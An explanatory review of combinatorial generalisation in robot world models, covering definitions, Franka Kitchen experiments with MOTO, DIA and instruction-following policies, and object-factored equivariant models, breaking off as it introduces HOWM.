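# Combinatorial generalisation in robot world models: from single-object demonstrations to new combinations of objects

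## What counts as a new combination, and how it is measured

A robot world model is a learned model that predicts how a scene will change when the robot acts. Given the current state of a kitchen counter and a proposed arm movement, it outputs the next state or camera image. Some versions take a written instruction instead of a movement. Combinatorial generalisation is correct behaviour on combinations of parts that each appeared in training, but never together. Robots need it because no practical set of recordings can include every arrangement of objects. The number of possible arrangements grows exponentially with the number of objects, as Biza, Kipf and colleagues (2022) note in *Factored World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*.

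In the hardest version of the problem, every training recording shows the robot handling a single object, and the test requires it to handle several. For example, one recording shows the robot opening a microwave door, another shows it moving a kettle to a burner, and in the test it must do both in one run. The test is zero-shot if the robot gets no further training on the pair.

### World models and their two uses

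The idea of a world model goes back to an early proposal by Jürgen Schmidhuber for a controller with an extra module, trained to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traces the term from there to Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), who showed that an agent could train entirely inside its own learned simulation. It writes a world model as a probability distribution p(sₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁, rₜ | sₜ, aₜ) over the next state s, the next observation o and the reward r, given the state and the action a at time t. The state is often latent, meaning a compact list of numbers that a neural network computes from camera images, with no explicit entry for "kettle" or "door".

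*World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines world models by their function, requiring them to predict how the outside scene changes when the robot intervenes. A policy, which maps observations and a goal to actions, does not qualify unless it also predicts the future. Neither does an inverse model, which computes the action needed to reach a desired state, nor a reward model, which only scores outcomes.

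Training usually starts from demonstrations, which are recordings of the robot doing a task under human or scripted control. Each recording consists of triples of state, action and next state, and an optimiser adjusts the model until its predicted next state is close to the recorded one. To predict several steps ahead, the model takes its own output as its next input, so small errors build up.

Demonstrations are weak training data for this purpose because an expert tends to take the same action every time in a given state, so the data rarely show what a different action would have done. In *AnyGoal*, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) make this precise with a predictor that ignores the action and outputs whatever followed the expert's choice in each state. If the expert's choice depends only on the state, and the scene responds without randomness, this predictor has zero error on the demonstrations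 but is useless for comparing actions, because it predicts the same outcome for all of them.

Planning requires comparing actions. A common planner draws a few hundred random action sequences, runs each through the world model, and scores each by how close the predicted states come to the goal. It keeps the best sequences, draws new ones near them, and repeats this a few times. This search is called the cross-entropy method. The robot then executes the first action or the first few, takes a new observation and plans again, in a loop known as model predictive control.

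The other use is to train a policy on imagined experience. The world model generates trajectories, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on them as if they were recordings, as in the Dreamer family of systems. This is appealing for unseen combinations because the model can generate scenes in which several objects have moved, even if no demonstration contains one.

In *MoCoDA*, Pitis, Creager and colleagues (2022) give a reason not to train the policy directly on the demonstrations. They expect one-step predictions to carry over to new arrangements of objects more readily than long-run judgements about what to do. In pool, for example, when the balls are far apart, each ball's next position depends on that ball alone, so a one-step prediction can treat them separately. The best shot, however, depends on where all the balls are, because later collisions matter. This is a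 hypothesis about complex physical systems, and they concede that policies do sometimes generalise directly.

### Marginal support and joint support

Nam and colleagues describe a scene by its factors, such as an object's position or the pose of the gripper, together with the robot's action. The marginal support of a factor is the set of values it takes somewhere in the training data, whatever the other factors are at that moment. The joint support is the set of full combinations that occur together. Pairing every seen value of every factor with every seen value of all the others, and with every seen action, gives the combinatorial space:

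C× = Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_K × A

Here Z₁ to Z_K are the marginal supports of the K factors and A is the set of actions in the data. A fair test of combinatorial generalisation uses combinations that are inside C× but outside the joint support.

Even with only two objects, demonstrations can cover every state of each object without covering every combination. Suppose a microwave door is either shut or open, and a kettle is either on the counter or on a burner. One demonstration opens the door and another moves the kettle. Together they show both states of each object, so the marginal supports are complete. The joint support contains only three combinations: door shut with kettle on counter, door open with kettle on counter, and door shut with kettle on burner. The fourth, door open with kettle on burner, is in the combinatorial space but in neither demonstration.

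*Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) applies the same construction to classifiers. *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models* (Duan, He and colleagues, 2025) applies it to decision-making under the name "out-of-combination" generalisation.

In practice, the definition is imprecise. Positions are continuous, so two recordings almost never share exactly the same state, and Nam and colleagues instead use statistical thresholds on how densely the data cover a region. Researchers also have to choose the factors, and Duan and colleagues accept that the same environment can have several sets of basic elements, depending on how finely it is divided. A robot that has never encountered a mug inside an open microwave faces a new object if that arrangement counts as a single element, but a new combination of familiar objects if the mug and microwave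 count separately.

### Problems that resemble it

If a robot has trained on mugs but not teapots, a teapot is outside the marginal support of its training data. *Toward Compositional Generalization in Object-Oriented World Modeling* (2022) uses the term "compositional generalisation" only for unseen combinations of known objects, not for unseen objects. *Rearrangement* (2020), a proposal for a robotics challenge, uses "weak generalisation" for known objects in new arrangements and "strong generalisation" for new objects in new environments.

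New positions are also separate from new combinations. If the kettle starts in a position absent from the demonstrations, the model must interpolate between positions it has seen or extrapolate beyond them. *Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues, 2023) excludes both from the combinatorial problem.

Stitching causes the most confusion, partly because *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (2024) calls it "combinatorial generalisation". Stitching joins pieces of recorded trajectories that pass through a shared state. In *D5RL*, a benchmark that includes simulated kitchens, Rafailov, Hatch and colleagues (2024) explain that if the data show how to get from A to B and from B to C, an algorithm should work out how to get from A to C. Every state along the way is in the data, and only the pairing of start and goal is new.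 Duan and colleagues contrast this with a scene that is itself new, in which a car must avoid a tree and wait for a pedestrian at the same time, after training in which trees and pedestrians never appeared together.

Stitching cannot solve the two-object kitchen because the two demonstrations share only one arrangement of the objects, the reset state in which both begin, with the door shut and the kettle on the counter. Neither demonstration moves the kettle with the door already open, so there is no segment to join on after the door is opened.

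Tasks that look like stitching can become combinatorial when they involve several objects. In *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) trained agents in a grid world to carry boxes from one quarter of the board to an adjacent quarter, then tested them on carrying boxes to the diagonal quarter, which two such moves can reach. A deep Q-network, a standard method that learns the long-run value of each action, was nearly perfect with one box but scored 0% with four. With several boxes, an agent can leave some in the intermediate quarter and carry another on to the diagonal quarter, which produces an arrangement that never occurred in training.

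### From mild to strict

*Relational Structural Causal Models* (2026) observes that combinatorial generalisation has no agreed definition, and there is no standard scale of difficulty either. The tests in use can still be roughly ordered by difficulty.

The mildest test pairs a familiar object with a familiar receptacle that it never went into during training. For example, a robot trained to put a fish in a pan and a carrot in a bowl must now put the fish in the bowl. In a somewhat harder test, the robot performs one known subtask, meaning one object-level step, among objects that never appeared together in training. A new order of subtasks is harder still. Each subtask is familiar, but it must start from a handoff state, the physical state that the previous subtask leaves behind, and a new order creates new handoff states.

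The strict test requires the robot to manipulate more objects than it did in any demonstration. In the extreme case, each demonstration involves one object and the test involves several. *Relational Structural Causal Models* similarly distinguishes varying the features of a fixed set of objects from varying the set itself, for example by going from two stacked blocks to three.

The difficulty of a test depends on more than the number of objects moved. Bortkiewicz and colleagues also trained agents to move two boxes while a third already stood on its target, then tested them on moving all three. Most methods did well, but training had already covered the arrangements of boxes in the test, and only their pairing with the goal was new.

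The HookSweep2 task of Pitis and colleagues is stricter. A simulated robot uses a long hook to sweep boxes to one side of a table. In every recording, the robot sweeps one of two boxes and leaves the other near the centre. The test requires both boxes on the same side, which no recording shows. Two reinforcement learning algorithms trained on the raw recordings succeeded in 2.0% and 0.7% of attempts. Pitis and colleagues then trained a world model that accounted for which parts of the scene could influence which others, and used it to generate experience covering the missing arrangements. The algorithms' success rates rose to 64.7% and 84.0%. With a model that lacked this structure, the same procedure reached 15.3% and 26.0%.

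The effect is large, but it depended on Pitis and colleagues supplying the pattern of influences and concentrating the generated data on the box positions that mattered for the task. The experiment measures how much a correct assumption of independence helps a model that already has it, and does not show a robot discovering such an assumption.

### Seven kitchen objects

A kitchen with seven objects that are each either off or on has 2⁷ = 128 possible configurations. In this example, the objects are a microwave door, a kettle, two burner knobs, a light switch and two cabinet doors. ("On" means open for a door and on the stove for the kettle.) Seven demonstrations each start from the reset state, with everything off, and switch on a different object. They visit 8 configurations, the reset state and the seven in which a single object is on, and never visit the other 120.

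The demonstrations cover an even smaller share of the possible changes. Any of the seven objects can go from off to on while the other six are in any of 2⁶ = 64 settings, so there are 7 × 64 = 448 possible single switches. The demonstrations show 7 of them, always with everything else off. A model that has to learn each switch separately has therefore seen under 2% of them, while a model that treats the objects as independent has only 7 rules to learn, one per object, and has seen an example of each. This advantage grows quickly with the number of objects, since twenty objects have more than ten million possible single switches but only twenty rules.

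The demonstrations do not establish those rules, however. The microwave was shut in every recording of the knob, so the data fit both "turning the knob lights the burner" and "turning the knob lights the burner if the microwave is shut". A preference for the simpler rule has to come from the model's design, other training data or some bias in the learning process.

Wiedemer and colleagues tested this with images. They trained networks to draw two small coloured shapes from a list of each shape's properties. In the training images, one shape stayed in a base configuration while the other varied, as in single-object demonstrations. They measured R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always drawing the average image. A network that drew both shapes together scored 0.948 on new images like those in training and −0.500 across all combinations. A network of matched size that drew each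 shape separately and then overlaid them scored 0.957 and 0.951 on the same two tests. However, this second network had the overlay rule built in, and both networks received the true properties of each shape. A robot with a camera is given neither the rule nor the properties, and its objects interact in more ways than overlapping in an image.

### Where independence fails

Contact is the clearest case in which objects are not independent. A kettle that slides into a pan moves the pan, and no recording of the kettle alone contains that effect. Pitis and colleagues deal with contact by assuming only local independence, meaning that the space of states and actions divides into regions, and what influences what is fixed within each region. For an undivided model of a world with |S| states and |A| actions, the number of training samples that guarantees a given accuracy grows roughly as |S|²|A|.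 With k separate mechanisms and m regions, it grows roughly as mk²(|S|²|A|/m²)^(1/k), which is exponentially smaller. But m is likely to grow exponentially with the number of objects, because they can touch in so many ways. Pitis and colleagues show that the reduction in samples is still large if the data cover the mechanisms in every region, but single-object demonstrations cannot cover a region in which two moved objects collide.

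One object can block the way to another without a collision. For example, an open microwave door may obstruct the path that the arm took to the kettle in all the kettle demonstrations. The rule that grasping and lifting the kettle moves it still holds, but the recorded motion no longer gets the gripper to the kettle.

An open door may hide a burner from the camera, and the model then has to predict an object missing from the image. Wiedemer and colleagues needed two base configurations for the front shape in their experiment, because a single one would have hidden the same part of the rear shape in every image. When they kept the two shapes so close together that parts of the rear one never showed, the divided network's score across all combinations fell to 0.589.

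The count of 128 configurations leaves out another factor in the state, the arm's starting pose. Every demonstration begins with the arm in its rest position. In a composed task, one made of two or more subtasks, the second subtask begins with the gripper wherever the first one left it, perhaps still beside the microwave handle. Single-object demonstrations never show a kettle motion starting from that pose.

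### Three levels of measurement

Experiments on unseen combinations report three quantities. Prediction error is the distance between the model's predicted states or images and the actual ones, after one or more steps. Planning success is how well a search through the model's predictions finds actions that lead to a goal. Researchers measure it by checking whether the search ranks an expert's actions above random ones, or by executing the chosen actions towards a nearby goal. Task success is the share of trials in which the robot completes the whole task.

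Low prediction error does not guarantee good planning. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) found in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that the accuracy of one-step predictions does not always track control performance. One reason is that prediction error is averaged over recorded states, while a search favours the states with the best predicted scores. As Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) point out in *Mismatched No More*, an agent may exploit the small fraction of states where an otherwise accurate model is wrong.

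*Modeling What Changes* (2026) tested a planner on pushing one of three objects to a goal. The planner solved every episode when it used the true simulator as its model, but none when it used either of two learned models. Random actions solved 15%. The planner's search had led into states unlike the training data, where one of the learned models predicted that objects would slide 5 to 10 cm with nothing touching them. After the other model was retrained on more varied data, the planner solved 23% of episodes with it, which was not significantly better than random actions.

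Planning can fail even when every prediction is right. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) had a planner use the real simulator to plan five steps ahead. Its success rate fell from 92% when the target was five steps away to 41% when it was twenty steps away. A learned world model reached 40% at twenty steps, so better prediction would barely have helped at that distance. The planner struggled because its score rewarded getting closer to the target at every step, but a gripper often has to move away from an object before it can grasp it.

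A world model can also predict worse than others but work better for planning. In *FF-JEPA* (2026), the world model with the worst prediction error on every benchmark was still the second-best for planning on one set of manipulation tasks. That comparison covered only four world models per benchmark, which is too few to show how often the two rankings differ.

A model can also rank actions well without the robot finishing the task. When Alrasheed and colleagues had the learned model predict as far ahead as the target, it reliably ranked an expert's actions above random ones on four tasks, even at thirty steps. Yet when the planner controlled the robot on sixteen tasks with a thirty-step lookahead, it completed only 47% of episodes. The ranking test always started from a state in an expert's run, whereas a robot carrying out a task has to continue from the state its own earlier actions produced.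 This problem is worse for tasks made up of several subtasks. If four subtasks each succeed 90% of the time, all four succeed together only about 66% of the time, assuming that the state each subtask ends in doesn't make the next one harder.

Some evaluations test a model's predictions by executing them. *RoboWM-Bench* (2026) converts the videos that world models generate into robot actions and runs those actions in simulation. Across four video models, success rates on closing a drawer, pushing a button and cutting a sausage ranged from 0% to 40%. All four models scored zero on turning off a tap, assembling a burger and folding clothes.

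A completed task also doesn't show that the world model predicted it correctly. Wang and colleagues observe that some systems benefit from prediction mostly during training, when it improves the network's internal representations, and gain little from predicting futures at test time. The policy may also be good enough to complete the task alone. Running the same robot with and without the model's predictions shows whether they help. Alrasheed and colleagues did this with a vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy that builds on a pretrained vision-language model and takes camera images and a written instruction as input. The VLA succeeded in 65% of trials across 16 tasks by itself, and in 77% when a world model chose among eight actions the VLA proposed.

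## Four kitchen objects never demonstrated together: the MOTO experiment

The seven-object kitchen in the earlier example is a simulation called Franka Kitchen, which Abhishek Gupta and colleagues introduced in 2019. A robot arm operates the objects, including a sliding cabinet and a hinged one. In *MOTO*, Rafailov, Hatch and colleagues (2024) trained a world model on camera images from this kitchen and found that it could predict a combination of four objects that no recording contained. Their robot eventually completed that combination in 90.5% of attempts, but by then it had practised for 500,000 simulator steps.

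*MOTO* (2023) first appeared at the Conference on Robot Learning, and its world model follows a design from 2020. Researchers still use the same kitchen and the same combination of objects missing from the demonstrations, so later results help show how much of MOTO's success came from the world model.

### The recordings and the missing combination

People made the recordings by controlling the simulated arm in virtual reality. Most recordings show four subtasks in a row, and the average is 3.98 objects per recording. In the D5RL benchmark, Rafailov and colleagues count 513 recordings of 22 different combinations of four objects. There are 35 ways to choose four objects from seven, so at least 13 are missing. (Papers disagree on the size of the dataset. Nasiriany, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Learning and Retrieval from Prior Data for Skill-based Imitation Learning*, put it at about 600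 recordings.)

The held-out task is to open the microwave, move the kettle to another burner, turn on the bottom burner and flip the light switch. Each subtask appears in the data, and so do groups of three, but no recording contains all four.

This task has two names, which makes published scores easy to misread. It is called "partial" in D5RL and MOTO, but "mixed" in D4RL, an older benchmark built on the same recordings, as *DIA* (Sohal, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes. A second task, which a few recordings do complete, is called "mixed" in D5RL and "partial" in D4RL.

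| Target objects | Recordings with all four | Name in D4RL | Name in D5RL and MOTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microwave, kettle, bottom burner, light switch | None | Mixed | Partial |
| Microwave, kettle, light switch, sliding cabinet | 17 in the D4RL data | Partial | Mixed |

The first is "the held-out task" below, and the second is "the demonstrated task". In both, the robot earns one point at every time step for each target object in its correct position, so the reward at an episode's final time step is the number of objects correctly placed, from 0 to 4.

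### How MOTO works

MOTO receives one 64-by-64-pixel image per step from a single camera. It gets no readings of the arm's joint angles or the objects' positions, and the arm often blocks the camera's view of the object it is handling.

The world model therefore needs a memory. At each step, an encoder compresses the new image into a latent state, using a memory of earlier images and actions to fill in what the image doesn't show. A second network, the dynamics predictor, predicts the same latent state from the memory alone. Two decoders then produce an image and a reward from the latent state. Training adjusts all of these networks together so that the decoded images and rewards match the recordings and the predictor's output matches the encoder's. Once the predictions are good, the model can turn a sequence of actions into a sequence of predicted images and rewards without a camera.

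This design comes from DreamerV2, a general-purpose reinforcement learning system. Unlike the object-factored models that other researchers have run in the same kitchen, it represents the whole kitchen in one latent state, with no built-in separation between objects such as a burner knob and a light switch.

MOTO adds a safeguard against the model's mistakes. It trains seven dynamics predictors, which tend to agree where recordings are plentiful and to differ where they are scarce. It then subtracts their disagreement from the predicted reward:

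r̂(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) = r(sₜ₊₁) − α·u(sₜ, aₜ)

Here r is the reward the model predicts for the next state, u is the standard deviation across the seven predictors, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty steers the policy away from states where the model is probably wrong. It also hinders combinatorial generalisation, because the predictors are most likely to disagree about combinations missing from the data. Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that too strong a penalty can stop a policy from going beyond its data.

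The policy learns mostly from imagined experience. MOTO encodes a recorded state, runs the policy inside the world model for some steps, and adds up the predicted rewards. A network called the critic estimates the future reward after the last imagined step. The critic learns from both imagined and recorded steps.

MOTO also trains the policy to imitate successful recordings. Since no recording shows the held-out task being completed, Rafailov and colleagues applied this imitation term to the first three objects only. The policy could copy how to handle the microwave, kettle and burner, but it had to use the world model or practice to learn to add the light switch.

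Practice begins after 10,000 rounds of training on the recordings. The robot attempts the task in the simulator, then MOTO adds the attempt to its data and updates the world model, critic and policy 50 times before the next attempt. This online fine-tuning lasts for 500,000 simulator steps, almost four times as many as all the recordings contain. Judging by the total number of updates, that is roughly 1,300 attempts.

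### What the model predicted before practice

Rafailov and colleagues tested the world model after training it on the recordings, before any practice. For examples of the held-out task, they used episodes in which the fully trained robot had completed it. They gave the model the frames in which the robot deals with the first three objects, followed by the robot's remaining actions without images. The model had to predict what those actions would do.

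The model's predicted images showed the microwave, kettle, burner and light switch all in the right configuration. The predicted reward averaged 3.63 and reached 4 in some episodes, although no training recording had a reward above 3.

This is good evidence that the model can predict a combination it has not seen, because a model that had only learned which final rewards occur in the data would have predicted at most 3. But the average of 3.63 somewhat overstates this ability, since the frames the model received already showed three objects done. It only had to predict the fourth point, and on average it predicted 0.63 of it. That average could mean that the model predicts a flipped switch in about two thirds of episodes, or that it is unsure in all of them.

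The test also used only successful episodes, so a model that predicted success whenever the arm moved towards the switch would have done well. A planner needs a model that predicts failure when the gripper misses.

In a second test, Rafailov and colleagues let the policy act inside the world model, where it reached an average final reward of 3.52 and completed the tasks for all four objects. This shows that the policy could use the model's predictions, but not that its actions would work in the simulator, because the policy had trained to maximise the reward that this same model predicts. Any model error that inflated the predicted reward would also raise the score.

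Rafailov and colleagues made a similar distinction, concluding that the agent could generalise combinatorially but that "the offline dataset is not enough to adequately learn the environment dynamics". They show success in the actual simulator at this stage only as the start of a learning curve, and give no number for it in the text. The two averages, 3.63 and 3.52, therefore measure prediction and planning inside the model, not the zero-shot success rate.

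A theorem that they adapt from earlier work helps to explain why practice mattered. It limits how far the robot can fall short of the best possible policy:

J(π\*) − J(π̂) ≤ 2α·ε(π\*)

J is the total reward a policy earns in the real environment, here the simulator. π\* is the best policy there, π̂ is the best policy according to the penalised world model, and ε(π\*) is the model's average uncertainty along the path that π\* takes. π̂ can therefore earn much less reward than π\* only if the model is uncertain somewhere along that path. On the held-out task, the path ends in a combination missing from the recordings, where high uncertainty is most likely and the guarantee is weakest. Practice adds data on this part of the path. Rafailov and colleagues tracked both sides of the inequality during practice on this task, using the predictors' disagreement to estimate uncertainty. The shortfall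 in reward stayed within the limit, up to a choice of scale.

### What practice added

After 500,000 steps, MOTO completed the held-out task in 90.5% of attempts, compared with 13.5% for DreamerV2. On the demonstrated task, MOTO succeeded in 100% of attempts and DreamerV2 in 77.5%. Several methods without a world model made some progress but stalled before completing all four objects on either task. Rafailov and colleagues say they were the first to solve Franka Kitchen from images.

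They also took the 90.5% as showing that the world model generalises combinatorially, which is harder to accept. After the robot's first success, the held-out combination was in the training data, and each later success added another example. The model may well have helped the robot to find that first success, since training pushes a policy to reach for the switch if the model predicts a fourth point for it. But a robot can also find the fourth object by trial and error, and the final success rate doesn't show which of these happened.

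The comparison with DreamerV2 doesn't isolate the effect of the world model either, because both systems use the same world-model architecture and differ mainly in how they train the policy. Rafailov and colleagues removed the disagreement penalty, the imitation term, or both, and every reduced version did far worse than full MOTO on the held-out task. Most of the 77-point gap therefore seems to come from how MOTO uses predictions to train its policy.

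Another experiment suggests that the robot gained much of its skill through practice, at least on the demonstrated task. When Rafailov and colleagues cut the recordings from 563 to 250 and then to 100, chosen at random, the robot learned just as fast.

Without the imitation term, policies also earned reward in undesirable ways, such as knocking the kettle into place or smashing the light switch with the robot's head. The reward depends only on where the objects end up, so a policy can complete a task in this kitchen in a way that a real robot could not safely repeat.

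### A step from three objects to four

The recordings MOTO learned from covered most of the held-out task. Sohal and colleagues count 233 of about 550 recordings that complete three of the four target subtasks. *Dual-Process Atomic Skill Learning* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026), which holds out the same combination, notes that some recordings begin with the same first three subtasks in the same order. In these, the robot opens the microwave, moves the kettle and turns on the bottom burner, then goes on to a different object from the fourth one in the target task.

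The seven-object kitchen has 448 possible ways to change one object's state, and the held-out task requires four such changes in a row. If the robot follows the recorded order, the first three are in the data. The only new one is flipping the light switch when the microwave is open, the kettle has been moved and the burner is on. This is the smallest possible step beyond the data in this kitchen, but it is not stitching, because no recording contains the final state.

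If each recording showed only one object, three of the four transitions in the same task would be new, and the arm would begin each of those three from an unfamiliar pose. MOTO's recordings already show the arm moving from one object to the next, and they contain as many objects as the test does. The result concerns an unfamiliar set of four objects, and it does not show whether a model can go from one object to two, let alone four.

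The kitchen is also unusually uniform. Sohal and colleagues point out that the simulator returns the arm and every object to the same positions at each reset, so the robot never has to find the kettle in a new place. Rafailov and colleagues built a harder version for the D5RL benchmark, in which the kettle and microwave vary in type and position, and the textures, lighting and camera angles change between episodes. MOTO's kitchen experiments used only the standard version.

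### The same task without a world model

Sohal and colleagues show that a robot can learn the held-out combination without a world model. They used a diffusion policy, which produces an action by starting with random noise and removing it in small steps. They first trained the policy to imitate the recordings, then improved it through practice. Their method, DIA, estimates how much each noise-removal step contributed to the reward, whereas an earlier method, DPPO, gives essentially the same credit to every step behind an action.

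Neither imitation alone nor DPPO after practice ever completed all four subtasks of the held-out task. DPPO averaged 3.00 subtasks per episode, so it must have completed three nearly every time. It had mastered what the recordings show but had not learned to complete the new combination. DIA completed all four subtasks in 69% of episodes and averaged 3.71, so it must have completed three in nearly all the rest.

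DPPO did clearly worse with less data on the full combination. It averaged 3.99 subtasks when every recording completed the demonstrated task, 3.30 when only 17 of 551 did, and 3.00 on the held-out task, where none did. DIA fell much less, from 3.97 to 3.79 and then 3.71.

DIA's 69% is not directly comparable with MOTO's 90.5%. DIA received the positions of the arm and objects as numbers, which is easier than working from images. It also practised for about 6.7 million simulator steps, according to its listed settings, which is 13 times as many as MOTO. A world model may therefore save a lot of practice, though no experiment here compares the two approaches on equal terms. DIA's result does show that success after practice is not proof that a world model predicted the combination.

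D5RL gives plain imitation from images a score of 0.474 on the held-out task but does not state how it scales its kitchen scores. The score is most plausibly the share of the four available points, which would make 0.474 about 1.9 objects out of four and consistent with the 0% for imitation. A full-completion rate of 47.4% would be very surprising, because Sohal and colleagues' imitation policy never completed the task even with exact object positions.

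In the same table, imitation scored 0.461 on the demonstrated task and 0.474 on the combination it had never seen, a difference well within the variation between runs. If the scores do give partial credit, a robot can collect about half the points from familiar subtasks without reaching the point where the new combination begins. Scores of this kind are weak evidence about combinatorial generalisation unless they are close to 1. Practice raised the scores of some other methods in D5RL, but none matched plain imitation on the held-out task, where the best ended at 0.290.

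In D5RL's harder kitchen, imitation scored 0.072 on the held-out combination and 0.057 on the demonstrated one. These scores mean the robot rarely completes the task for even one object, so whether the combination was demonstrated hardly affects the result.

Imitation can do well when a few recordings show the whole combination. Nasiriany and colleagues used 18 recordings of the demonstrated task and added similar fragments from the other recordings. Their image-based policy succeeded in 95.7% of attempts, and in 95.0% when they removed all other recordings that involved the microwave. Their task used a different set of four objects, but the contrast with 0% on the held-out task suggests that a few complete demonstrations help an imitation policy a lot.

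### Three held-out instructions in 2026

Chen and colleagues turned the kitchen data into a test with written instructions. They labelled each recording with the four subtasks it shows, joined by "and", and held out three of the resulting instructions. This left 509 of the 566 recordings, covering 22 different instructions, for training.

The first held-out instruction is MOTO's combination, and the training recordings contain its first three subtasks in order. The second consists of the kettle, bottom burner, sliding cabinet and hinged cabinet, and the training recordings match only its first two subtasks. The third consists of the kettle, top burner, light switch and sliding cabinet, and no training recording begins with even its first two subtasks. The robot has 280 steps to complete each instruction and gets no practice (a zero-shot test).

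The system is an imitation policy without a world model. A slow part reads the instruction and, every 20 steps, picks one of a limited set of learned skills. A fast part turns the current skill into arm movements. Working from images, the system completed an average of 1.71 of 4 subtasks on held-out instructions and 1.74 on training instructions.

| Subtasks completed (from images) | Training instructions | Held-out instructions |
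|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 94.6% | 95.6% |
| At least 2 | 60.0% | 71.1% |
| At least 3 | 17.9% | 4.4% |
| All 4 | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Although the averages are nearly equal, the policy did much worse on the new combinations in the held-out instructions from the third subtask onward, after doing at least as well up to the second. The drop is uncertain because the 4.4% has a standard deviation of 7.7 points, which is what one would get if one of three training runs reached 13% and the other two reached zero.

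The policy's 0% success rate at completing all four subtasks is weak evidence about how it handles new combinations, because it managed only 0.3% on instructions it had trained on. None of the other systems compared that worked from images exceeded 0.4% on the held-out instructions. The best result with exact object positions was 0.9%, from LADS, which completed all four subtasks in 6.9% of episodes on training instructions. Chen and colleagues average over the three held-out instructions, so their results don't show whether the one closest to the training data was the easiest.

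Chen and colleagues also tested shorter compositions in another simulation, LOReL, where a robot arm can move a drawer, a tap and two mugs. The training data were 50,000 short recordings of robots acting under random policies, with instructions added afterwards. The test used 12 further instructions: two with one part, nine with two (such as opening the drawer and then moving the black mug) and one with three. From images, the policy succeeded on 32.5% of this set, against 53.3% on familiar single instructions. If each part succeeded independently 53.3% of the time, about 31% of attempts on the set would succeed, so combining the parts caused no visible additional failures. With exact object positions, the policy succeeded on 62.2% of familiar single instructions but only 23.6% of the set, compared with the 41% or so that the same calculation predicts.

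Chen and colleagues also tested a real robot arm on opening and closing a drawer and picking up a banana. The arm carried out two-part instructions, but its training data included ten recordings of each two-part task, so those combinations were not new.

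## World models that represent each object separately

An object-factored world model keeps a separate list of numbers, called a slot, for each object, and uses the same learned rules to predict how every slot changes. This builds in part of the knowledge that a light switch works the same way wherever the kettle is, whereas the design of MOTO's world model includes none of it.

In principle, this design gives combinatorial generalisation. When familiar objects appear in a new combination, each slot still holds an object like those in the training data, and the rules have already been trained on similar slot contents. The model should therefore predict the new scene about as well as the old ones.

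### What swapping the objects does

The shared rules usually take the form of a graph neural network. One small network, the edge network, computes a message from each object to each other object. A second, the node network, takes an object's own slot, the action and the sum of the incoming messages, and outputs the change to the slot or its new value. Biza and colleagues write a single layer as:

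z′ᵢ = hₙ(zᵢ, a, Σ_{j≠i} hₑ(zⱼ, zᵢ, a))

Here zᵢ is the slot of object i, a is the action, hₑ is the edge network and hₙ is the node network. Every object goes through the same two networks, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. The whole prediction step f is therefore permutation equivariant, which means that reordering the objects in the input reorders the prediction in the same way and changes nothing else:

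f(π(z), a) = π(f(z, a))

where π is any reordering. Suppose a kettle stands 10 cm along a counter and a mug 30 cm along it, and the action pushes whatever is at 10 cm forward by 5 cm. Given the list (kettle at 10, mug at 30), an accurate model predicts (kettle at 15, mug at 30). If the input is (mug at 30, kettle at 10), an equivariant model must predict (mug at 30, kettle at 15). An ordinary network treats the two lists as unrelated inputs and has to learn both.

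If all seven objects in the kitchen followed the same rule, which is unrealistic, this property would reduce the 448 possible single switches to seven cases, which differ only in how many of the other six objects are already on. A single demonstration would cover the case in which none are. Single-object demonstrations would leave the other six cases unseen, because reordering the objects doesn't change how many are on.

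In those six cases, the edge network has to compute messages between pairs of states that didn't occur together in training. The prediction will be right if the network has learned to send nothing between objects that don't affect each other, but equivariance doesn't guarantee this. Real kitchen objects also move in different ways (a door swings, a kettle slides), so each slot must record what kind of object it holds, and the shared networks have to learn how each kind behaves.

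### The Object Library

In *Toward Compositional Generalization in Object-Oriented World Modeling*, Linfeng Zhao and colleagues designed a test in which equivariance does cover the new combinations. Each scene shows K objects from a library of N. The model trains on some sets of K objects and is tested on others, but every object in the library appears somewhere in training. In their simplest example, the library has four cars facing different directions and each scene shows two of them, so there are six possible scenes.

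Their formal definition uses object replacement, a permutation σ of the library that exchanges each object for another. A replacement can also change the action, because each car moves relative to its own heading. In their conference talk *Toward Understanding Compositional Generalization in Object-Oriented World Modeling*, Zhao, Kong and colleagues (2022) show a replacement that turns "move right" into "move left". For example, a south-facing car moving right and a north-facing car moving left both go west.

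The equivariance error measures how much a replacement changes the model's prediction:

λ = E[ |T̂(s′ | s, a) − T̂(σs′ | σs, σa)| ]

T̂(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the model gives to next state s′ after action a in state s, and E is the average over transitions and replacements. If λ is zero, the model treats a scene with replaced objects exactly like the original. Since a replacement can turn any set of K objects into any other, accuracy on the training sets then carries over in full to the held-out sets. (A model that made the same mistakes in every scene would also have an error of zero, so the definition is useful only for a model that predicts its training scenes well.)

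Zhao and colleagues could not use λ as a practical measure because, in a world without randomness, any small inaccuracy in the predicted state pushes λ to its maximum of 1. They instead measured the generalisation gap, which is the model's score on training sets minus its score on held-out sets.

### The binding problem and HOWM

The simplest equivariant design gives every object in the library its own slot, in the same order as the actions. This wastes computation because most library objects are absent from any one scene. With 20 objects in the library and 5 on the board, the network computes 20 × 19 = 380 messages per step, but only 5 × 4 = 20 of them connect objects that are present.

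With only K slots, however, a slot no longer belongs to a particular object. The objects in an image have no natural order, so a red triangle may be in slot 1 in one frame and slot 3 in the next. In the Object Library, an action is a list with one entry per library object, and the model must work out which slot holds the object that each entry controls. This binding problem has two parts: matching actions to slots and matching slots between frames.

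Zhao and colleagues proved that the smaller model loses nothing if its binding is correct. Its equivariance error is then the N-slot model's error multiplied by the number of possible sets of K objects, so if one error is zero, the other is too. Their Homomorphic Object-oriented World Model (HOWM) tries to learn the binding from data in four steps:

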